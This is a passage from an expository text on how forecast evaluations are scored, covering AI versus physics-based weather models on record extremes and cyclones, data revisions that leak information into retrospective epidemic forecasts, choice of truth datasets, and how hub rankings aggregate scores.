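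For probability forecasts, the equivalent is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which adds up Brier scores only for thresholds above t:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

It penalises a forecaster for giving too little probability to an extreme that happens, and for giving any probability to one that doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of 38°C and an 80% chance of 33°C. The mean is 34°C, below the record of 35°C. The table compares the scores the forecaster should expect with this belief.

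| Answer | Outcome-weighted squared error | Threshold-weighted squared error | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38°C | 0 | 16.8 | 2.40 |
| 34°C | 16 | 1.8 | 0.60 |
| 20% chance of 38°C, 80% chance of 33°C | – | – | 0.48 |

Under outcome weighting, the forecaster scores best by predicting the record, and would do so even if its probability were 1%. Under the threshold-weighted squared error, all forecasts up to 35°C score equally well and better than a forecast of the record, even though the record has a 20% chance of happening. Neither forecast would help someone who can take a cheap precaution and needs to know that chance.

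### The dispute over record-breaking weather

In 2026 researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether AI models can forecast record-breaking weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published that April, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared the physics-based model HRES with the AI models GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any value for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the period that supplied most of the training data for the AI models. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records over land, counting each grid cell and time separately.

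Across all weather conditions, most of the AI models had lower errors than HRES, but for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had lower errors at almost every horizon. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record fell, as if the forecasts had a soft cap. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to neural networks' difficulty with conditions outside their training data. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's press release, *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), quotes Zhang as saying that "for high-risk applications, one should not rely solely on AI".

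The growing error is weaker evidence for a cap than it looks. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecasts average a third of the outcome, so their shortfall also grows as the outcome becomes more extreme. HRES's shortfall grew much less, which is stronger evidence for a cap.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and ran other tests. In one, they kept only the cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. But this test leaves out every false alarm that HRES raised alone. Their precision-recall curves are a better test. They shifted each model's forecasts up or down by varying amounts, and each time computed the share of records the model caught and the share of its record forecasts that were right. For any given share of records caught, HRES's record forecasts were right more often than GraphCast's.

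In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026), Biegert, Allen and colleagues instead asked how much information the forecasts contain. If a model's forecasts of 33°C have often preceded 36°C, a forecaster who knows this can warn people of 36°C. They therefore replaced each forecast with a distribution of outcomes, estimated from what had followed the same model's other forecasts at that location. The only restriction was that a higher forecast could not lead to a lower distribution. They then computed the threshold-weighted CRPS of these distributions.

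By this measure, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable tested (temperature, wind, rain and air pressure) at every forecast horizon. The ranking hardly changed between ordinary and extreme weather.

This measures potential skill, which users get only if someone corrects the forecasts. Biegert and colleagues also estimated the corrections from the same year they scored. Only about a third of the grid points had any heat records that year, and those averaged about three each, so the method had very few examples to learn from. When they instead estimated corrections for Pangu-Weather and HRES from earlier years, the ranking largely held for the most extreme 1% of values, but more of the potential skill generally disappeared as the threshold became more extreme.

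The April and June studies also used different grids and different data as the truth, so it was unclear which difference mattered. In October, Biegert and Zhang settled this with Sam Allen and Sebastian Lerch in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026). They scored HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on the same records from 2022, against the same observations, and changed only the score.

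- On the outcome-weighted squared error, HRES was generally best and Pangu-Weather worst, as in April.
- On the threshold-weighted CRPS after recalibration, HRES led at short horizons but no longer led consistently, and Aurora and GraphCast beat it on cold records at medium and long horizons.
- On the threshold-weighted squared error, HRES was considerably worse than all three AI models at longer horizons, and Aurora was generally best.

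The counts for heat records explain the reversal.

| Heat records, 2022 | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Frequency bias | Share of threshold-weighted error from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 86% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 59% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 19% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 31% |

HRES predicted heat records about one and a half times as often as they happened, while Aurora predicted them little more than a third as often as they happened. Outcome weighting leaves out false alarms, which make up 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted error. The threshold-weighted squared error includes false alarms and weights them more heavily than misses.

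Biegert and colleagues also split the threshold-weighted error into two parts. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate cases with different outcomes, and miscalibration here is how far the forecasts are from the average outcome that follows them. All the models had similar discrimination, though Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. Most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration, which rose sharply for HRES at longer horizons.

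Neither score is neutral between the models. Training on squared error pushes an AI model towards forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes, which is rarely a record-breaking value, and the threshold-weighted squared error also favours the mean. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather and was not designed to report a mean. The researchers accept that their preferred alternative to outcome weighting may therefore favour AI models, and they leave open whether a suitable score exists for single-number forecasts of extremes.

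### Comparing ensembles with ensembles

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* by comparing systems that all give probabilities. They scored two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead.

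For heat records 72 hours ahead, WeatherNext2's Brier score was about 24% better than that of ECMWF's raw ensemble, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Weather services usually correct raw ensembles statistically before issuing forecasts, so the researchers also tested a corrected version of ECMWF's, which scored 14% better than the raw one.

ECMWF's ensemble also missed many records completely. Depending on the horizon, 39–45% of records were hotter than all 50 of its members, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2's 64 members. In London on July 19, 2022, the temperature was above every member of ECMWF's ensemble, even in the forecast made 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures close to the observed one.

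The share of records that exceeded every ensemble member covers only cases where a record happened, so a forecaster could improve it by exaggerating. Only 9–16% of records exceeded every member of the corrected ECMWF ensemble, about as few as for WeatherNext2, but the corrected ensemble forecast too many records. For every 100 records that its probabilities implied 72 hours ahead, only 72 happened, compared with about 97 for WeatherNext2 and 148 for the raw ECMWF ensemble. WeatherNext2 therefore caught more records than the raw ensemble without forecasting too many. It also did better on the Brier score, which penalizes false alarms.

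Wessel and colleagues also found that HRES had a much lower error on records than the mean of ECMWF's own ensemble. But HRES was hotter than the ensemble mean in more than 80% of these cases, and an evaluation that selects the hottest outcomes will favour the hotter forecast. By the April study's reasoning, the lower error would still make a single run the better forecast of extremes.

Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic AI models to have similar difficulties with records, since they were trained on the same historical data. If they did have such difficulties with record heat, they still performed no worse than the physics-based ensemble. This evidence covers one variable in one year, and the size of the AI models' advantage depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. ECMWF has also increased its ensemble's resolution since 2022.

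### Whose records, and at what cost

The April conclusion holds for some users of single-number forecasts. For every 100 heat records in the October comparison, HRES forecast 152, of which 53 were right. Aurora forecast 38, of which 27 were right. HRES therefore caught 26 more records and raised 88 more false alarms. As with Finley's tornadoes, the choice depends on how much harm each error does. Someone who takes the forecasts at face value should prefer HRES if missing a heat record is more than about three times as harmful as a false alarm. For cold and wind records, the same calculation puts the break-even point at about two. (These counts combine forecasts from 1 to 10 days ahead, so the break-even at any one horizon may differ.)

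That probably describes many people who issue warnings, but they can correct for a model's bias. A forecaster who knows that Aurora underestimates extremes could issue a warning whenever its forecast comes within a degree or two of the record, which would catch more records but raise more false alarms. Because discrimination was similar across most of the models, a correction like this could remove much of HRES's advantage. If forecasters can get probabilities, the AI ensembles are the better choice for heat. The April warning about AI models still applies to uncorrected single forecasts of cold and wind, and Wessel and colleagues did not test ensembles on either.

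### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

For tropical cyclones, the ranking of systems depends on which quantity they forecast as well as on the score. The US National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) defines track error as the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre, and intensity error as the absolute difference between the forecast and actual maximum wind speeds, averaged over one minute.

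AI models have generally forecast a hurricane's track much better than its intensity. Biegert and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Mark DeMaria and others as showing that AI models' track forecasts are competitive or superior but that the models persistently underestimate intensity. In the 2025 season, ECMWF's AI model beat its physics-based model on track but showed essentially no skill on intensity, according to *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), from the Miami television station Local 10.

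*TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, gives two reasons why AI models underestimate cyclone intensity. Global models, whether AI or physics-based, use grids too coarse to represent the strongest winds well. Developers have also generally trained AI models on ERA5, a gridded reconstruction of past weather in which cyclones are too weak. After a well-designed correction to its output, Pangu-Weather forecast intensity at least as well as much more sophisticated models. *AIFS-TC* (2026) likewise reports that a simple correction made intensity forecasts competitive with the best operational ones. As with heat records, the uncorrected forecasts contained more information about extremes than their errors suggested.

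Developers can also train a model on intensity directly. Google DeepMind trained a hurricane model on 45 years of cyclone records as well as on global weather data. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that, in preliminary figures for 2025, DeepMind's model was the best for both track and intensity in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Cangialosi and colleagues later confirmed that its average forecast slightly beat the Hurricane Center's official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the model was again ahead of the official track forecasts in both basins. So not every AI model forecasts intensity poorly, though many general-purpose ones do.

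A combined score can hide errors in a storm's intensity. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested GenCast and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, on 53 storms from 2025. Both predicted the tracks of most storms better than ECMWF's ensemble did, and their advantage on the CRPS was larger around cyclones than globally. But the winds they predicted were too weak, even after further training on ECMWF's operational data. The CRPS at each location depends on both where the strong winds are and how strong they are, so a model can score better by putting a storm that is too weak in the right place. Such a forecast would help officials decide which stretch of coast to evacuate, but engineers who need to know whether a roof will hold should score the maximum wind separately.

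Even average intensity error is a poor measure of how well forecasters predict the most dangerous cases, in which a storm strengthens sharply within about a day. In 2025, Cangialosi and colleagues found that the Hurricane Center's forecasters predicted this rapid intensification better than the models they used as guidance. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters caught more of these events and also had a higher critical success index, which is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. Gilbert applied the same ratio to Finley's tornado forecasts in 1884.

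## Deciding which observations count as the truth

Suppose a state's hospitals admit 120 influenza patients one week and 130 the next. When forecasts for the second week are due, some hospitals have not yet reported their admissions for the first, so the published count is only 90. A forecaster who uses the simplest baseline, "same as last week", forecasts 90 and is off by 40. An evaluator who tests the same rule a year later, on the completed data, gets a forecast of 120 and an error of only 10. The error is smaller because the later test uses a count that nobody had when forecasts were due.

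The recorded outcome can also change after it is published. Suppose the first published count for the fourth week is 95, and late reports raise it to 130. A forecast of 100 is closer to the first count, but a forecast of 125 is closer to the final one. The evaluator therefore has to specify the version of the data as well as the source.

### Why published counts change

Health agencies revise their counts when late reports arrive, when hospitals correct errors, and when officials reclassify cases. *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* (Shemetov and Weber, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon's Delphi group, describes some revisions to US hospital admissions that season as "massive", including those in Arizona, Minnesota and Missouri. An incomplete count for the latest week can look like the start of a decline. Shemetov and Weber report that nearly all the season's forecasting systems, including their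 own, tended to predict falling admissions, and they attribute this to the bias in the data.

Definitions also change. MacArthur and colleagues point out that in the US hub for COVID-19 variants, the models that assign each virus sample to a variant changed over time. A sample could therefore be assigned to one variant when teams made their estimates and to another when the hub scored those estimates.

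Forecasters working in real time have to allow for revisions to the data, so many first make a nowcast, an estimate of what the latest figures will be once they are complete. In *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026), every indicator was subject to revision, so the project combined its forecasting models with a nowcasting step. The nowcasts were convincing overall, but some were too high in early January because of the Christmas break.

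When data are revised after publication, a fair test needs two versions of them. The forecaster should get the figures available on the forecast date, and the forecast should usually be scored against the settled figures, because patients need beds whether or not a hospital has reported them yet. The first published count is the right outcome for someone whose decision depends on the announcement itself. If the forecaster also gets the settled figures as inputs, the test leaks information that real forecasters did not have and skips nowcasting, the work of estimating the current situation from incomplete reports.

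### Google's 11% improvement

Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) is a Google system that writes scientific software and is unrelated to the ERA5 weather reanalysis. A language model rewrites a program, the system runs and scores the result, and a search algorithm picks which version to rewrite next, favouring versions with good scores but also returning to ones it has rarely tried. For epidemic forecasts, the score is the WIS, so ERA searches directly for programs that lower it.

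Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, tested ERA on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season, after most of the season had passed. For each forecasting period, ERA ran a 2,000-step search, selected a program by its performance over the preceding six weeks, and used it to forecast admissions in 52 US jurisdictions for the current week and the next three. Its average WIS was 25.9, 11% better than the 29.1 for the ensemble that the CDC's COVID-19 hub had issued in real time.

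The six-week window kept each program from learning from later weeks, the usual precaution in a retrospective test, but it did not keep out later revisions to the data for earlier weeks. Aygün and colleagues used the data as they stood on May 1, 2025 for the whole season, and they acknowledge in their methods section that this ignored any differences from the data available on each forecast date. When ERA "forecast" from late December, it started from counts that hospitals had had four more months to complete, whereas the teams behind the CDC ensemble had started from the incomplete counts.

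Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, checked how much this mattered, using forecasts and data that the ERA team shared with them. They grouped the state-weeks (each a forecast date in one jurisdiction) by how much later revisions changed the last data point available to real-time forecasters. For each group, they calculated ERA's relative WIS by dividing its average WIS by the CDC ensemble's. A value below 1 means ERA did better than the ensemble.

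| Later change in the last data point | Share of state-weeks | ERA's relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

ERA had no advantage where revisions barely changed the last count, and a 31% advantage where they changed it by more than a quarter. Forecasts dated December 28, 2024, during the holidays, made up less than 4% of the test but 28% of the overall difference in WIS. Of the 1,430 state-weeks, the nine with the largest revisions made up 20% of that difference. In those nine, the ensemble's average WIS was 189 and ERA's was 88.

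Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the whole gain. Their table is strong evidence that leakage explains much of the gain, but ERA was also 5% to 8% ahead where the last count changed by only 1% to 10%. That seems a large lead for such small revisions to produce. Some of it may come from larger changes to earlier counts, which this grouping doesn't capture. When they instead grouped state-weeks by the number of admissions added or removed, ERA was only 2% ahead across all state-weeks with a change of 10 or fewer, though small states probably make up more of that group.

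Even the 1.00 in the first row may be too favorable to ERA. Real-time forecasters couldn't know which counts would later be revised. If they widened their intervals to allow for revisions, their scores were worse in weeks when the counts weren't revised. Rerunning ERA with the data that forecasters had on each date would be a more direct test, but Bracher and Funk did not do this.

Shemetov and Weber had already run an experiment of this kind with one of their own models in the same season. They gave the model the latest data instead of the data available at the time, to see how much a perfect nowcast could help. They report that this version generally beat all other models by a good margin for both influenza and COVID-19. Using the latest data could therefore be enough to rank a conventional model first, which makes leakage a plausible explanation for an 11% lead.

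Aygün and colleagues also report that 14 forecasting strategies produced with ERA beat the CDC ensemble. That comparison covers only three forecast dates, all in April 2025, and uses the same May 1 data. Bracher and Funk did not reanalyse it, but their objection applies to it too. The ERA team does not seem to have published a reply as of early December 2026.

### The same system in real time

Submitting forecasts in real time removes this kind of leakage, because nobody can use a revision that hasn't happened yet. Google's researchers entered a revised system in the CDC's hubs for the 2025–26 season. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) describe how the system generated varied programs for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV and combined their forecasts into an ensemble. This ensemble consistently matched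 or beat the CDC hubs' own ensembles, even though the system had little past data on RSV.

*Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) reported in May 2026 that Google's forecasts had the best season-average relative WIS for all three viruses. The most recent counts were then only days or weeks old and could still change. The CDC published its *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) on September 30, after the spring's counts had had months to settle. The same day, *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026) reported that the CDC had found Google's model the best at forecasting influenza admissions.

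Bracher and Funk call the real-time performance convincing and see no conflict between it and their reanalysis. The newer system combines many programs, while the earlier one chose a single program for each period, and a system's standing can change a lot from one season to the next. The 2025–26 results are therefore good evidence that the newer system forecasts well, but they can't confirm the 11% improvement for 2024–25.

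### Three versions of the weather

Most places on a weather map have no thermometer to check a forecast against, so evaluators usually treat a gridded estimate as the truth. A weather centre produces this estimate by combining observations with a physics-based model. ECMWF's operational analysis estimates current conditions, and its daily forecasts start from that estimate. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, uses an older version of the model, with a coarser grid and fewer observations.

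The operational analysis and ERA5 often disagree about extremes. Wessel and colleagues, who found that AI models did better in a comparison of ensembles on record heat, counted heat records over land in 2022, counting each grid cell and time separately. The operational analysis had 795,818 records and ERA5 had 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both, although many of the others fell on similar days in nearby cells. The datasets agreed more often on milder heat. The operational analysis matched 65% of the cases that ERA5 placed in the hottest 10%, but only 51% of ERA5's records.

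Some of these records may not reflect unusual heat. Wessel and colleagues took the old record for both datasets from ERA5's values for 1979–2017. Where the operational analysis is normally warmer than ERA5, it can therefore exceed the old record on a day that was hot but not exceptional.

Changing which observations counted as the truth also changed which ensemble was best at forecasting heat records. The table compares the Brier scores of the two AI ensembles, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with those of ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble.

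| Data used as truth | 72 hours ahead (midnight UTC) | 84 hours ahead (noon UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Operational analysis | Both AI ensembles better | Both AI ensembles better |
| ERA5 | ECMWF better | Both AI ensembles better |
| Weather stations | Both AI ensembles better, by 7% and 10% | Both AI ensembles better, by 16% and 19% |

Most of the AI ensembles' losses when scored against ERA5 came from records that appear only in the operational analysis. The AI ensembles gave these events much higher probabilities than ECMWF's ensemble did. An evaluator would count these forecasts as hits using the operational analysis but as false alarms using ERA5.

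### Why a model does well on its own training data

The two AI ensembles had learned from the operational analysis, including its detailed temperature patterns in the mountains, which ERA5 smooths out. They lost most of their advantage in mountainous regions when they were scored against ERA5. Wessel and colleagues also tested 2020 forecasts from an earlier version of GenCast that DeepMind had trained only on ERA5. That version clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble when scored against ERA5 but ranked last among all the models when scored against the operational analysis.

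A small example shows how this can happen to models that are equally good. Suppose that in one valley the operational analysis is always 2°C warmer than ERA5. One model learned from the operational analysis and the other from ERA5. Each predicts its own dataset without bias, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1°C. The expected squared error is the variance of the random errors plus the square of the bias:

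| Data used as truth | Model trained on the operational analysis | Model trained on ERA5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operational analysis | 1 + 0² = 1 | 1 + 2² = 5 |
| ERA5 | 1 + 2² = 5 | 1 + 0² = 1 |
| Station 0.5°C cooler than the operational analysis | 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 | 1 + 1.5² = 3.25 |

Each model easily beats the other when scored against its own training data, though both follow the day-to-day weather equally well. The first model scores better against the station's readings, but only because its training data happened to be closer to the temperature there. Someone who knew about the offset could correct either model by adding or subtracting a constant.

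Evaluators commonly score each model against the dataset it was trained on or started from, to avoid penalising it for systematic differences between datasets. This is a reasonable way to measure how well a model has learned to predict its own dataset. It is less helpful for choosing between models, because scores measured against different datasets are not directly comparable. A user who needs the temperature in a particular town also has to know how much the dataset differs from thermometer readings there.

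Wessel and colleagues consider the operational analysis more reliable than ERA5 because of its newer model, finer grid and additional observations. They also used readings from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI ensemble had trained on directly. The station readings supported the ranking from the operational analysis, but the AI ensembles' advantage in 72-hour forecasts was less than half as large against the stations as against the analysis.

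The ensembles also completely missed a much larger share of records when scored against stations. About half the station records (50–52%) were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with about a fifth at most in the operational analysis. For ECMWF's ensemble, the share rose from under half to 62–63%. One likely reason is that a grid-cell forecast describes an area, while a thermometer can be in an unusually hot spot within it. An official who issues heat warnings for a town should probably plan around the station figures.

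Station readings are not a fully independent check either, because both gridded datasets use them as inputs. Wessel and colleagues therefore also tried a Brier score that allows for errors in the truth. It treats the disagreement between the two gridded datasets as random errors in which events were classed as extreme. With this correction, the AI models did better whichever dataset was used as the truth. But some of the disagreement is systematic, particularly over mountains and coasts, so the correction may not remove all the advantage a model gets from its training data.

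### Fixing the truth before the forecasts arrive

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by settling four things in advance.

1. **Name the source and a freeze date.** For influenza admissions, this could be the count that the National Healthcare Safety Network shows on September 1 after the season. Late reports then have time to arrive, and nobody can choose a more favourable version afterward. The rules should also cover what happens if the source changes its definitions.
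2. **Archive every version of the data.** This includes the other data that forecasters use as inputs, such as emergency department visits, because agencies may revise those too. Developers can then test a system on what it would have known on each date. This is the practical way to compare thousands of candidate programs, since nobody can wait a season for each score.
3. **Prefer real-time submission for the final comparison.** Bracher and Funk recommend this for tests that use the forecast hubs. If only a retrospective test is possible, the evaluator can repeat their check and see whether a system's lead disappears where the data barely changed.
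4. **Score the forecasts against a second source of truth.** Ideally, none of the competing systems trained on it. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should publish both results and state which data produced each.

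## Turning many scores into one ranking

Once the observations are fixed, the evaluator of a forecast hub has thousands of scores for each model and usually wants a single ranking. The obvious method is to average the scores, but when errors are measured in patients, the average depends mostly on the places with the most patients, so choosing how to average is another way of choosing what to score.

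### One large state and one small state

Suppose that a large state has 2,000 admissions in a week and a small state has 20.

| | Forecast for large state | Forecast for small state | Mean absolute error | Mean absolute error of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,900 | 40 | 60 | 0.37 |
| Model B | 1,600 | 22 | 201 | 0.16 |

A wins easily on raw counts, and the small state hardly matters. A would still win if it had forecast 200 admissions there, ten times the true number. B wins when the scores use logarithms, because forecasting 5% too low is an error of only 0.05 and forecasting double is an error of 0.69, whatever the size of the state.

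The logarithmic error also measures how well a model predicts growth. If the large state had 1,000 admissions the week before, its admissions grew at a rate of ln 2 = 0.69 a week, while B forecast a rate of ln 1.6 = 0.47. The difference, 0.22, is B's logarithmic error for that state.

Both rankings are reasonable. Someone who manages a national stock of antivirals should care more about the 400 patients B missed in the large state. Bracher and colleagues defend raw counts for a similar reason, which is that raw counts direct attention to the places with the most illness. An official in the small state, or anyone watching for the start of a wave, would learn more from the logarithms.

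### How far the scale changes rankings

*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) compared the two scales on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 locations from March 2021 to December 2022, made by seven models in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. For case forecasts two weeks ahead, the WIS rose roughly with the 0.88 power of the median forecast, so a place expecting 100,000 cases would have a WIS about 3,000 times that of a place expecting 10. On the log scale, their scores would differ by only about a factor of two, and the place expecting 10 cases would score worse.

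For any single forecast, the two scales ranked the models much alike. When scores were averaged over many dates and places, the models' relative scores differed considerably between the scales, and more so at longer horizons. The hub's ensemble ranked first on both. For cases, the largest changes were for the ILM-EKF model, which did better on the log scale because its overshoots were penalized less, and for the baseline, which did worse.

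The scales also penalise different mistakes. Forecasting a continued rise after the peak produces a large error in the number of patients but a moderate relative error, whereas missing the start of a wave produces a small error in patients but a large relative one.

The baseline did worse because it often gave substantial probability to a count of zero, which is very far from any positive number on a logarithmic scale. Bosse and colleagues added the usual 1 to every count before taking logarithms, but the choice of constant also affects the average. When they added 0.001 instead, the smallest places had the most influence on it. A very large constant brings back the weighting of the raw counts.

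Rankings of US influenza models were also stable at the top and changed more lower down. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports no notable differences between the raw and logarithmic scales, and the same five models led on both. But in 2022–23, JHU_IDD-CovidSP ranked last of 18 on raw counts, with a relative WIS of 1.88, and sixth on logarithms, with 0.82. Its intervals contained the outcome about as often as the leading models' did, so a few very large misses probably explain its raw score.

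### What FluSight did in 2023–24

CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* shows how many choices go into one ranking. Twenty-eight teams had submitted forecasts from 36 models, and the CDC ranked them as follows:

1. It took logarithms of the forecasts and the admissions before computing the WIS.
2. It left out national forecasts, because national counts are so much larger than the states'. It also left out forecasts for Massachusetts from December 9, 2023, because of doubts about the data.
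3. It excluded models that had submitted less than 75% of the possible forecasts, which left 28.
4. It computed the geometric mean of each model's WIS and divided it by the baseline's geometric mean for the corresponding forecasts.

By these rules, the FluSight ensemble did better than 27 of the 28 models. Only UMass-flusion beat it. Nine models did worse than the baseline.

Leaving out national forecasts can reverse a conclusion. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tested ensembles that give more weight to models with good recent scores. In 2022–23, the three that used a weighted mean had a national WIS (lower is better) 2.3 to 3.6 times that of the ordinary FluSight ensemble, which takes an unweighted median. On state forecasts, ensembles built with the same three methods beat the ordinary one by 5%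 to 11%.

The ordinary ensemble's average WIS that season was 2,590 for the country and 62 for a state. In a plain average over the country and 52 jurisdictions, the national forecast would make up about 45% of the total. Since national admissions are the sum of the states' admissions, the average would also count many errors twice.

The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product, and it suits ratios well. Suppose a model's WIS is half the baseline's on one target and twice the baseline's on another. The ordinary average of these ratios is 1.25, which makes the baseline look better. If the evaluator divides the baseline's scores by the model's instead, the average is still 1.25, but the model looks better. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, so the model and the baseline tie.

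But a geometric mean gives less weight to occasional very bad scores than an ordinary mean does. A model with scores of 1 and 100 has a geometric mean of 10, and so beats a model that scores 20 both times. Ordinary means of 50.5 and 20 would reverse that ranking. The Delphi group found that a simple linear model it had used for influenza in 2024–25 was usually right but occasionally "catastrophically wrong".

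Ranking by the geometric mean gives the same order as ranking by the average logarithm of the scores, and Bosse and colleagues show that taking logarithms after scoring makes a score improper. In their simulation, the outcome's logarithm had a standard deviation of 1, but a forecaster could get the best expected result by reporting 0.9, so the reward for overconfidence was small. Taking logarithms of the data before scoring, as in the CDC's first step, does not make the score improper.

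### When models skip forecasts

Missing forecasts make plain averages unfair. Suppose there is one easy week and one hard week, and Model B skips the hard one.

| | Easy week | Hard week | Average of submitted forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Model B | 12 | – | 12 |
| Baseline | 15 | 120 | 67.5 |

B has by far the best average, although A did better in the only week they both forecast. Hubs therefore often use pairwise comparison. For each pair of models, the evaluator takes only the forecasts that both submitted and divides one model's average score by the other's. A's ratios are 10/12 = 0.83 against B and 55/67.5 = 0.81 against the baseline. B's are 1.20 against A and 0.80 against the baseline. The geometric mean of the ratios is 0.82 for A and 0.98 for B, so A ranks first. To get a relative WIS, the evaluator divides each model's geometric mean by the baseline's,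 so that the baseline scores 1.

Pairwise comparison can reverse a ranking based on average scores when a model hasn't submitted every forecast. Influpaint, an influenza forecasting model, had an average WIS of 61.1 in 2022–23, apparently better than the baseline's 67.7. But it had submitted only 76% of the forecasts, and its relative WIS from pairwise comparison was 1.05, worse than the baseline.

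*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026), written by the model's developers, gives its ranks for later seasons among models that submitted at least 70% of weekly forecasts. In 2023–24, it ranked 24th of 27 on absolute WIS and 20th on relative WIS. In 2024–25, it ranked first of 36 on absolute WIS and 11th on relative WIS. Missing forecasts and the weight each measure gives to large states may each explain part of these differences.

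Even the absolute ranking depends on what the evaluator includes. For 2024–25, Delphi names PSI-PROF, not Influpaint, as the influenza model with the best average WIS, so the two analyses must have used different models, forecasts or versions of the data.

Pairwise comparison can't show how a model would have done in the weeks it skipped. A team whose model handles peaks badly can still gain by skipping those weeks. The 75% rule limits this, but a quarter of a 30-week season is more than seven weeks, enough to skip many states' peaks. A stricter approach would fill each gap with the baseline's forecast. A team would then gain from skipping a week only if it expected to do worse than the baseline, and users could get the same benefit by switching to the baseline that week.

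### Why 1,380 targets are not 1,380 tests

Evaluators can also count the targets on which one system beats another, instead of averaging scores. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, reported that their AI weather model, since overtaken by newer ones, had a lower error than HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 targets in 2018, and a significantly lower one on 89.9%.

The 1,380 targets are 69 quantities, each forecast at 20 horizons from 12 hours to 10 days. The quantities are five atmospheric variables at each of 13 pressure levels (heights in the atmosphere), plus temperature, air pressure and two wind components near the surface. If a model puts a storm in the wrong place, it will probably get the pressure and both wind components wrong at several heights and at later horizons too. Lam and colleagues left one of the two surface wind components out of another comparison because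 the two are "highly correlated".

By the formula used earlier for influenza peaks, 1,380 results with an average correlation of 0.1 would provide only about as much evidence as 10 independent ones. The correlation is just an example, but it shows how much the number of results can exaggerate the evidence. If two systems were equally good, either would very rarely win 60% of 1,380 independent targets, but one of them would usually win at least six out of ten.

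The forecasts within each target are also correlated, because errors persist from one day to the next. Each comparison used about 730 forecasts, two a day for a year. Lam and colleagues estimated that these were worth between 16 and 501 independent forecasts, depending on the target, and allowed for this in their significance tests, which still strongly favoured GraphCast on most quantities. When they smoothed both models' forecasts to minimise error, GraphCast still won on 88.0% of targets. Its lead over HRES on squared error was therefore real, but the 90% doesn't measure the size of that lead, since a win by 0.1% counts as much as a win by 10%.

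The percentage also depends on which targets are on the list. GraphCast did not win significantly on about 139 of the 1,380 targets, and about 136 of these were at the two highest levels tested, in or near the stratosphere. Excluding the highest level raises the percentage from 89.9% to 96.9%, and excluding both raises it to 99.7%. Few people need forecasts for those heights, so the higher figures may be more relevant to most users. However, the researchers left rainfall off the list because of known biases in the ERA5 data.

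Lam and colleagues published the full scorecard in a format like ECMWF's, with a coloured cell for each variable, level and horizon. It shows that the losses cluster high in the atmosphere, which an overall percentage would not show. They also broke results down by region, though large regions can hide local problems. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) found a weakness specific to southern Brazil during part of the year.

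### Showing the result for every user

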